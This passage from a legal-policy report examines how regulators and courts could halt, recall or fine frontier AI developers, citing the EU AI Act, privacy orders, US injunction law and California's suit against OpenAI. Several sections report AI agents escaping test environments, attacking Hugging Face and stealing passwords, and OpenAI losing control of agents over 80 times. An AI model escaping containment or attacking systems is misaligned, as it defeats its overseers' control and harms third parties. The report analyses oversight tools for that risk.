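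An older case about animal feed is closer to an AI recall because the science was uncertain. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to livestock, because it might breed bacteria that resist treatment in humans. Its maker, Pfizer, failed to get the ban suspended in 1999, and in Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002) the court upheld the ban but held that a regulator cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk. A failed evaluation or a real escape would probably count as more than hypothetical, while a general forecast about what future models might do would not.

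### Does the power reach training and internal use?

The power to restrict, withdraw or recall concerns a model's availability on the market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). A model in its first training run has no customers, so the provider has nothing to withdraw. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers commenting on the recent AI incidents think the Act's research exemption also covers testing.

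But some duties begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, and it may learn this before or during the training run. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins when its large pretraining run starts, and later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model. Under the same guidelines, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

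Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use and examines several arguments that it does. The most persuasive starts from the fact that developers rarely use a bare model and usually build it into a system with software tools and permissions, such as a coding agent. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Recital 97 treats a model inside the provider's own system as placed on the market once the system is in service. On this reading, the Act covers the model inside an internal coding agent.

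Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that a company places a model on the market simply by letting its own staff use it for business. This argument is weaker because it would erase most of the Act's distinction between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

Even the better argument has two problems. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU, but many frontier models are used for their first months by engineers in California. Recital 97 also excludes a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for the next training run might fit this exclusion, but one that escapes and steals people's passwords should not, because it affects their rights.

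If the Act does cover internal models, the Commission would still need a measure it could apply to them. The best candidate is a request to reduce risk, because Article 93 does not tie that measure to the market. After an evaluation, the Commission could plausibly ask a provider to pause further training of a model already on sale in Europe until the provider fixed a fault. The same request would be much harder to justify for a new pretraining run. The Commission could instead warn the developer that it would keep the finished model out of Europe. That might change the developer's plans, but it would not stop anyone from stealing the weights before release.

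### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for when these talks are not enough. The talks began in 2025, and the Commission expected them to continue or intensify once its powers took effect. They are less formal than the structured dialogue in Article 93 and cannot by themselves produce binding commitments.

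Limited staffing helps explain the preference. The AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. Political pressure may matter too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

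In August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Some developers of advanced models received none. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said this was because the Commission had already held close dialogue with them. Such dialogue saves work for a small office, but informal answers carry less legal weight. A provider that gives a false answer to a formal request risks a fine.

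OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and by 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Lawyers and trainers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Hennis (2026) doubts that it did in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act is easier to apply to this attack because one of the two models behind it was already a commercial product. It would be harder to apply to an escape that involved only an unreleased model.

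OpenAI did not file a formal report on a later discovery, the "RubyGems" incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to the news site Euractiv in September and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the company still decides first whether a breach is serious.

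On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and models that improve themselves. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, as Uuk reports. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to support stronger steps, up to removing models from the market.

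Four months of questions is not slow by the Commission's standards. According to Christoph, none of its early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year. But a developer can replace its leading model in that time, and written answers cannot prove that a test environment is secure. The AI Office could now evaluate a model on sale in Europe, where it has clear authority. Its authority over internal testing is unclear, but it could use the structured dialogue to seek commitments on that.

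### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a data protection authority temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data without showing that a model is dangerous. Processing includes almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people. AI developers process personal data when they train on web pages that contain it and when users type it into a chatbot.

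On 20 March 2023 a software bug exposed the chat titles and payment details of some ChatGPT users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, without a hearing. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it to train models and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people.

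OpenAI blocked Italian users almost at once and began talks with the Garante. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, choose a proper legal basis for training and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data. The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline.

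The Garante lifted the order before deciding whether the training was lawful. It announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, almost 21 months after the order, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. If the Garante had needed a full finding before acting, ChatGPT would have run unchanged for most of that time.

The block was also easy to evade. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose over the same period.

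Italy might not be able to act as quickly against OpenAI today. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads. OpenAI had no such base in March 2023, but its Irish company took over its European services in February 2024. The Garante could now act alone only in exceptional circumstances, and for at most three months.

### Brazil's order against Meta

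On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to stop training AI models on Brazilian users' public posts. It also suspended the part of Meta's 26 June privacy policy that allowed this training. The authority cited the lack of a suitable legal basis, poor information for users, obstacles to opting out and the use of children's data. It acted before a full investigation because it saw an imminent risk of serious damage to users' rights that would be hard to repair.

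Meta had five working days to show that it had complied. The authority refused Meta's request to reconsider but allowed it another five working days. In mid-July Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out form and exclude the data of people under 18.

The daily fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais, or about $9,000. Meta's revenue that year averaged about $450 million a day, so the fine alone can hardly explain why it complied. Brazil is one of Meta's largest markets, and the authority could have taken harsher measures later.

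Meta kept developing models throughout the suspension. On 23 July, three weeks in, it released Llama 3.1, its largest model until then. The order kept one source of data out of future training runs but did not restrict Meta's use of any other data.

An informal request delayed Meta's plans for longer in Europe. In June 2024 Meta postponed training AI on European users' posts after the Irish data protection authority asked it to, and did not start until May 2025. Regulators and campaigners also took disputes over AI training to court in Ireland and Germany.

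### DeepSeek and later cases

In its next major case, the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek refused to cooperate, replying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before. But the company had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, so Italians could still download the model or use it through other companies. The Garante had no practical means of reaching DeepSeek's computers in China.

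South Korea had more success with a request. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025 on the advice of the country's privacy commission. DeepSeek restored them on 28 April, after revising its privacy policy.

In October 2025 the Garante acted against Clothoff, an app that turned photographs of real people into fake nude images. Its operator was based in the British Virgin Islands. This order came closer to a safety measure than the earlier ones, because the Garante's main concern was what the app let users do to other people.

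| Order | What had to stop | Time before the order | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Processing data of people in Italy | 10 days after a data leak | About 4 weeks | Notices, a way to object, age checks |
| Brazil and Meta, 2024 | Training on Brazilian users' data | 6 days after the new policy | 59 days | Notices, easier opt-out, no data from minors |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Processing Italian users' data | 2 days after the first questions | No end date | No conditions announced |

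### American settlements that required deletion

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' data. In 2022, the diet company WW agreed to a similar requirement after its weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' consent.

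Deletion removes the benefit of breaking the law. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the technology it built with them. But the remedy came years after the conduct began, and the companies agreed to it in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose it without their consent.

The same remedy would be far harsher for a frontier model. The unlawful data might be a tiny part of the training text, but nobody can reliably remove its influence from the finished weights, so developers would have to throw away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took the view that authorities can order a model erased if milder measures are not enough, but that any order must be proportionate.

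Deleting a model for safety reasons would end the danger of theft if no other copies existed, but it would also destroy the evidence that the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve. Deletion in a privacy case does not have this drawback.

The FTC has also acted on grounds closer to safety. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security in its shops for five years and to delete the related images and models. The FTC relied on its power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

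A frontier model that is likely to cause serious injury might fit those words, but the FTC has since become more cautious. In 2024 it barred Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the FTC should not treat a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud. He later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order. An order to stop a model because of its dangerous abilities, before anyone has misused them, would face the same objection.

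### From a privacy order to a training stop

OpenAI and Meta obeyed within days or weeks, although both orders rested on preliminary findings. This weakens the claim that large AI companies would ignore a provisional order. But neither company gave up much by obeying. OpenAI lost one national market for a month, and Meta lost one source of data. A company told to halt its main training run would lose much more and would be more likely to go to court.

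Privacy law could stop a training run in Europe. Text collected from the web contains many names and personal details, and a ban on processing them could make the whole dataset unusable. But the developer could get the ban lifted by fixing its data practices, and the resulting model might be just as able to design a weapon. If the data protection authority's real concern was the weapon, a court could annul the order because the authority had used its powers for the wrong purpose.

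Safety regulators would also find it harder to say when a stop should end. The Garante took 12 days to give OpenAI a list of changes, and anyone could check most of them by visiting the website. Completing a similar list would not prove that a model will not escape from its test environment. A safety order could therefore last much longer than four weeks, or officials might lift it on weak evidence because they could not justify keeping it.

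A national block would also achieve much less for a safety regulator than for a data protection authority. When OpenAI blocked Italian users, it stopped collecting new data from them, which was much of what the Garante wanted. But a dangerous model blocked in one country could stay available elsewhere, as the British government argued when it rejected a kill switch.

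## Court injunctions and emergency relief

A government that wants to halt an AI developer must persuade a judge if no agency has the power to issue a stop order. State officials in California, New York and Illinois must currently do this. The federal Attorney General would also have to go to court if a developer defied a stop order under the FRONTIER Act. A judge can act within hours, but the usual test for an injunction suits harm that has already begun much better than predicted harm.

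### From a restraining order to a permanent injunction

A plaintiff who needs immediate relief first asks for a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can grant one without hearing from the defendant if sworn evidence shows that irreparable harm would come before the defendant could respond. An order granted this way lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it, which can be for another 14 days, or for longer if the defendant agrees.

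A preliminary injunction comes next, and a judge can grant one only after the defendant has received notice. Both sides usually file evidence and argue at a hearing. If the plaintiff wins the case, the judge can replace the preliminary injunction with a permanent one. The defendant can later ask the court to modify it if circumstances change.

California's courts follow the same sequence. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), dated Friday 10 April, an anonymous plaintiff asked the San Francisco Superior Court to order OpenAI to cut off one ChatGPT user. The plaintiff sought a hearing the following Monday, and a later one at which OpenAI would have to explain why the court should not issue a preliminary injunction. State law normally requires that later hearing within 15 days of a restraining order.

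| Order | Does the judge hear the developer first? | Usual wait | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Not always | Hours or days | Up to 14 days in federal court, or 28 with an extension; usually 15 to 22 in California |
| Preliminary injunction | Yes | Weeks or months | Until the court decides the case |
| Permanent injunction | Yes, normally at a trial | Often years | No fixed end |

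A private plaintiff usually has to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Federal and California rules exempt the government, so a developer wrongly enjoined at the government's request would have no bond to claim against.

### The four-part test and an uncertain catastrophe

In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that:

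- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
- the balance of hardships favours it
- an injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, a standard the Supreme Court rejected as too lenient. It also ruled that the Navy's need to train its crews outweighed the possible harm to whales.

The word "likely" causes most of the difficulty for an AI regulator. Suppose officials put the chance that a model will contribute to a $100 billion catastrophe at 2%. On the earlier comparison of costs, a 45-day stop costing $900 million would be worthwhile if that chance were at least about 1.1%. But a judge asked whether the catastrophe is likely would have to say no, however large it might be. Mass deaths are plainly irreparable, since money cannot undo them, but the regulator would still have to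 show that they are likely.

When a judge balances the hardships, the developer can document its idle chips and lost customers in detail, while the regulator can offer only a range of estimates, disputed by experts, of the harm it wants to prevent. The judge may give more weight to the developer's losses because they are easier to prove.

Some judges have been more flexible about how likely the harm must be. In Michigan v. Army Corps of Engineers (2011), five states wanted to close shipping locks near Chicago to keep Asian carp out of Lake Michigan. Nobody could say how likely an invasion was. A federal appeals court accepted that a real but uncertain chance was enough at the preliminary stage, because the states could never reverse an invasion. It still refused the injunction, partly because closing the locks would be costly and partly because federal agencies were already working hard to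 stop the fish. An AI developer with a credible repair programme could likewise argue against an injunction on the ground that it is already working to fix its model.

A regulator has an easier case if it can point to a broken rule. It doesn't need to forecast anything to prove that a developer skipped a required test, and it can then argue that nobody knows how dangerous the model is because the test never took place. This would help the regulator show that its case is likely to succeed, though the judge might still want evidence of likely harm.

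The test is even harder to meet when the law is unsettled. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* describes how several music publishers objected that Anthropic had trained its Claude models on their song lyrics without permission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to bar that training while the case continued. *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the court as finding that the publishers had not shown that the training was likely to harm them. The court also declined to decide at that stage whether copyright law allows such training. The case is a poor guide to harm that involves deaths, because money can make up for a lost licence fee. But a safety regulator relying on a new statute would face similar doubts about the law.

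### Starbucks and the FRONTIER Act's enforcement clause

Some courts used to apply an easier test when a federal agency asked for an injunction. Starbucks fired several workers who were organising a union in Memphis, and the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that protects union activity, asked for an injunction to reinstate them while it decided their case. The lower courts asked only whether the Board had reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, and whether an injunction would be "just and proper". The Board could meet the first condition with any legal theory that was not frivolous.

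In Starbucks v. McKinney (2024), the Supreme Court held that even when a statute authorises injunctions, judges must apply the traditional four-part test unless Congress clearly tells them otherwise. If an AI law simply let an agency "seek an injunction", the agency would therefore have to prove that irreparable harm was likely.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General can sue in the federal district court in Washington to enforce an emergency order. If the Attorney General shows that someone has violated the order or is about to, the court "shall issue" an injunction, restraining order or other order requiring compliance. The government does not have to show irreparable harm or that other remedies, such as fines, would be inadequate.

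The clause also lets the government act before any breach, for example if a cloud company's records showed that a halted training run was due to restart that night. An injunction would be stronger than the bill's daily fines, because a judge can punish contempt with fines that grow until the developer complies, or by jailing the executives responsible.

A judge might still have some discretion. In Hecht Co. v. Bowles (1944), the Supreme Court interpreted a wartime price-control law with very similar wording, under which an injunction, restraining order "or other order shall be granted" once the government showed a violation. A Washington department store had broken the rules through honest mistakes and corrected them quickly. The Court held that the judge did not have to issue an injunction. A developer that left one forgotten copy of a model running could cite this case. The case would help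 much less if the developer meant to keep running the model, because the FRONTIER Act requires that any order issued instead of an injunction also secure compliance.

The bill is much less generous to a developer that wants emergency relief. Normally, a judge can suspend a government order if the company challenging it shows that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Under the bill, the court may suspend a final order only if it "determines" that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would prevent a judge who thought the developer would probably win from pausing the order before reaching a final decision on whether it was lawful. With orders that last 90 days, the difference could decide the case in practice. Congress could make the bill fairer by letting the court suspend an order under the ordinary test.

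### California v. OpenAI

The first large test of these tools against a frontier developer's safety practices may come in a state court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

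The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had broken its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

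The deception claim is easier to prove, because a judge can compare OpenAI's statements with its records without having to predict anything. But winning it might change little inside the company, because OpenAI could obey an order against misleading statements by describing its tests more candidly without changing how it runs them.

The nuisance claim could apply to the tests themselves. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares, such as clean water or a safe road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from it. This argument cleverly avoids the problem of uncertain harm, because the cost of extra defences is a present loss even if no further attack occurs.

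A California appeals court has already used nuisance law to prevent future injuries. In People v. ConAgra (2017), the court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, although many of the children the order would protect had not yet been harmed. OpenAI can answer that the lead paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI stopped using the research model behind most of the attack in July. It can also argue that an attack on one company did not affect a whole community. The state would reply that the later incidents make the danger look like a continuing practice.

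Xinhua reports that Bonta wants binding orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, along with restitution, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the violations. Those profits would be difficult to calculate. An internal test of agents brings in no revenue, so the state would probably have to show that OpenAI gained customers through misleading safety claims.

### No sign of a request for emergency relief

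The complaint's title mentions an injunction but no temporary restraining order, and press reports of the case do not describe any motion for emergency relief. If the state has not filed one, OpenAI can keep training and testing until a judge rules, unless the state files such a motion later.

California law would have made the request easier than in federal court. In IT Corp. v. County of Imperial (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the state's Supreme Court held that if a law provides for injunctions and a public body will probably prove a violation, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

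Bonta may have held back because the state still lacks evidence about OpenAI's current tests. His office served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A lawsuit gives the state the right to demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. If the state found evidence of another poorly contained test, it could ask for an injunction against that test, which a judge would be much more likely to grant than a general order to be safe.

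OpenAI's response also makes it harder for the state to show an emergency. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. The pause lasted less than a week and proves little, but OpenAI can cite it to argue that it stops training when necessary. The state could reply that a company that decides when to pause may also resume too early.

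Even a successful motion might take months. In May 2020, California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft under the state's unfair competition law, arguing that their drivers were employees. A judge granted a preliminary injunction on 10 August. An appeals court paused the injunction during the appeal and upheld it in October, but voters changed the law in November, before the injunction had taken effect. A frontier developer could train and release a new model in that time.

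OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, points to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That other companies have the same problem is not much of a defence, since a widespread danger can still be a nuisance. The new safeguards matter more, because an injunction is meant to prevent future conduct rather than punish past conduct.

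The case has barely begun. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The article mentions no ruling. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

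### Why the state used general law

SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for a civil fine but does not expressly let the state ask for an injunction. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees who face retaliation for reporting risks. Its duty to report a loss of control applies only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did in the Hugging Face attack. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge forbid a practice even if nobody has been hurt.

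Under the Unfair Competition Law, a breach of almost any other statute counts as an unlawful business practice, so Bonta could try to seek an injunction based on a breach of SB 53. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies fits SB 53's requirement that a large developer follow its published safety framework. OpenAI would answer that the legislature chose fines as the remedy and that a court should not add another. But remedies under the Unfair Competition Law add to those in other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, so the state probably has the better argument.

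General laws may also survive if Congress overrides SB 53. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, so a state court could probably still order OpenAI to isolate its test machines. An order to disclose every future incident would be more doubtful. The bill bars new state incident-reporting rules for AI developers, and the order would resemble one even though it came from a general law.

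Florida has taken the same route. Its Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, asking for an injunction and the abatement of a public nuisance. The case concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT, which is easier to show than a risk from AI agents that escape.

General law gives companies little guidance, since a developer can only guess which tests a judge would consider a nuisance. After a few nuisance cases, a developer might accept a detailed statute as the safer option.

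### A request to stop all new models

Four days before Bonta sued, four campaign groups asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their request is much closer to a training stop than Bonta's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as Bonta's suit.

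The groups cite the companies' own statements as evidence of danger. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the risk that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a share-offering document in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is good evidence of irreparable harm, because a victim could not collect damages that nobody can pay. The 25% figure is less helpful because it falls short of "likely" and covers the whole future of AI, not what one company's next model would do while the case was pending.

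State law gives the groups some flexibility. In Butt v. State of California (1992), the state's Supreme Court explained that a plaintiff with a stronger legal case can get a preliminary injunction on weaker evidence of harm, and vice versa. But private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice. Groups can sometimes do this by showing that they diverted staff to deal with the practice. California judges may also decline an unfair competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy, and they could easily see a ban on new models by five of the leading developers that way.

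The main weakness of the campaign groups' request is therefore its breadth. They are asking a judge to impose the kind of industry-wide limit that Congress has been debating, whereas Bonta is asking a judge to correct one company's conduct on the basis of incidents that have happened.

### Emergency applications in Ireland and Germany

Courts in Europe have already received urgent requests under data protection law to stop AI training. On 7 May 2024 the social media company X began using public posts by European users to train its chatbot, Grok, but it did not offer those users a way to opt out until July. In early August X's lead regulator in the EU, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, asked the Irish High Court to suspend or restrict the processing.

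The Commission used, for the first time, a section of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 that allows such an application when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It argued that X had processed many users' posts without an opt-out, and it was concerned that a new version of Grok was about to come out. X called the requested order overbroad and complained that the regulator had singled it out.

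On 8 August, within days of the application, X agreed to suspend its use of European posts that it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September the Commission ended the case after X made that promise permanent, so the judge did not decide whether the training was lawful.

The threat of a court order was enough to get a promise from X, but X, like OpenAI in Italy and Meta in Brazil, gave up little. It released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after its first promise. The Commission did not open a full inquiry into Grok's training until April 2025.

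In May 2025, a consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction against Meta. Meta had announced that it would start training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users on 27 May. The organisation argued that Meta had no legal basis for this under the GDPR and that combining data from the two services would break the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms.

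The court held a hearing on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. On a preliminary assessment, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and could not achieve the same result by a less intrusive method. The data was already public, users could object, and Meta had taken steps to make individuals harder to identify. The court also did not consider the planned use a prohibited combination of data. It noted that its view of the GDPR matched the Irish regulator's, which had by then decided not to act against Meta.

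The two cases show that courts can act in time to affect a company's training plans, since the German judges ruled four days before training was due to begin. The results differed largely because of who brought each case. In Ireland, X faced the regulator that would later judge its conduct and could fine it. The German case was brought by a consumer group, which had to persuade the judges without the regulator's support. A safety agency that had tested a model would be in a stronger position than the consumer group, though a judge would still need some way to assess the agency's forecast of what the finished model could do. Neither court had to assess such a forecast, because both cases concerned the rights of people whose posts a company was using.

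### Should a judge or an agency decide first?

Under the US Mine Act of 1977, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, except the people needed to remove the danger. The order takes effect at once and lasts until an inspector decides that the danger has passed. Once the order is issued, the mine's operator can appeal it to an independent commission.

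A federal workplace safety inspector cannot close a factory, even after finding an imminent danger there. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the inspector must warn the employer and workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. If a judge issues a restraining order without notice, it lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to sue, the workers can ask a judge to compel the Secretary to act. Congress gave judges the power to shut plants after employers objected to letting inspectors do so on their own authority.

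Mining is the better comparison in that only a few companies build frontier models and a limited number run mines, so specialised officials could know each one well. An AI agent can also do damage within hours, before government lawyers have collected sworn statements.

A mine inspector can see a cracked roof, and closing the mine by mistake may stop work for a shift. Officials who halt an AI model would rely on disputed test results, and a mistake could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A cabinet member also has more political motives than a mine inspector. These differences are reasons to involve a judge early.

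A simple comparison shows how much the delay before a judge's ruling matters. Let w be the share of the agency's orders that are mistaken, C the daily cost of a stop, T the number of days before a judge reviews it and H the harm from a real danger. Let q be the chance that a real danger causes this harm while officials wait for a judge's permission. Letting the agency act first is better when

(1 − w) × q × H > w × C × T

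An agency should issue a stop order before a judge rules if the expected harm from waiting exceeds the expected cost of mistaken orders. Suppose half the orders are mistaken, a stop costs $20 million a day and the harm would be $10 billion. If a judge reviews each order after five days, the agency should act first if, when an order is justified, the chance of the harm happening during the wait for a judge is above 1%. If review takes 45 days, that chance must exceed 9%.

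The comparison favors judges because it assumes they never approve a mistaken order or refuse a good one. It also ignores the deterrent effect a power to issue orders quickly might have. Even so, it suggests that the better question is how soon a judge should review an agency's order. An agency order that expired after about five days unless a judge extended it would be fast enough for most emergencies, and would harm a wrongly stopped developer far less than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days.

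The FRONTIER Act gives nobody a way to challenge a Secretary of Commerce who leaves a dangerous model running. Congress could copy another idea from workplace law and let employees or verifiers ask a court to review an arbitrary refusal to act. This would help if political pressure kept the Secretary from acting. A judge should still be slow to overrule the Secretary's technical judgment, but could at least require the Secretary to give reasons.

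### Anthropic's enforcement options

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 lists several ways to combine enforcement by agencies and courts, and leaves the choice to lawmakers. An agency could seek fines for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects a violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use, but none of these remedies would halt a training run.

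Under the option that Anthropic calls "court enforcement", the agency could obtain these remedies only by suing. For imminent catastrophic risks, lawmakers could fast-track such cases or allow provisional remedies that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who stopped a model can also prolong the stop. Anthropic's provisional remedies would end unless an independent judge agreed to continue them, which makes them the better safeguard against mistakes and retaliation. Anthropic does not suggest a length for the period, although that would largely determine how well the safeguard worked.

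Even with a fast track, the agency would have to show likely irreparable harm to get a preliminary injunction after Starbucks, unless the law clearly set a different test. To change that test, Congress would need to add a clause like the FRONTIER Act's, perhaps limiting the judge to deciding whether a violation had occurred and whether the remedy was proportionate.

Another option, "cabined discretion", would stop the agency from relying on its own view of the risk. It could act only on one of four violations:

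- the developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models as deployed, even with safeguards.

A judge could decide most of these questions quickly from documents, without forecasting anything. The limits would make it harder for an official to punish a company for its opinions. Anthropic would also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic has an interest in limiting an agency that would regulate it, and its dispute with the Defense Department gives it a particular reason to want such protection.

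The agency could, however, do little about a danger that no evaluator had yet described. An escape like the one in July 2026 is not on the list of violations. If a developer's paperwork was in order and its last evaluation was favourable, the agency would have to wait for a new risk assessment or evaluation, and the framework requires developers to publish risk reports only every six months. Adding a confirmed loss of control outside a test environment as a fifth violation would close most of this gap, and a judge could still verify it from server logs.

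## Civil fines and how large they must be

A court order or stop order achieves little if a developer loses less by disobeying it than by obeying. The American fines now in force are tiny compared with what a leading model can earn. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, every 18 minutes. The EU's fines and those in the two federal bills could reach hundreds of millions, but even these may be less than a developer would gain by keeping its best model running.

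### The maximum fines

| Law or bill | Conduct it punishes | Maximum fine | Who imposes or collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, withholding information or access, defying a measure | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
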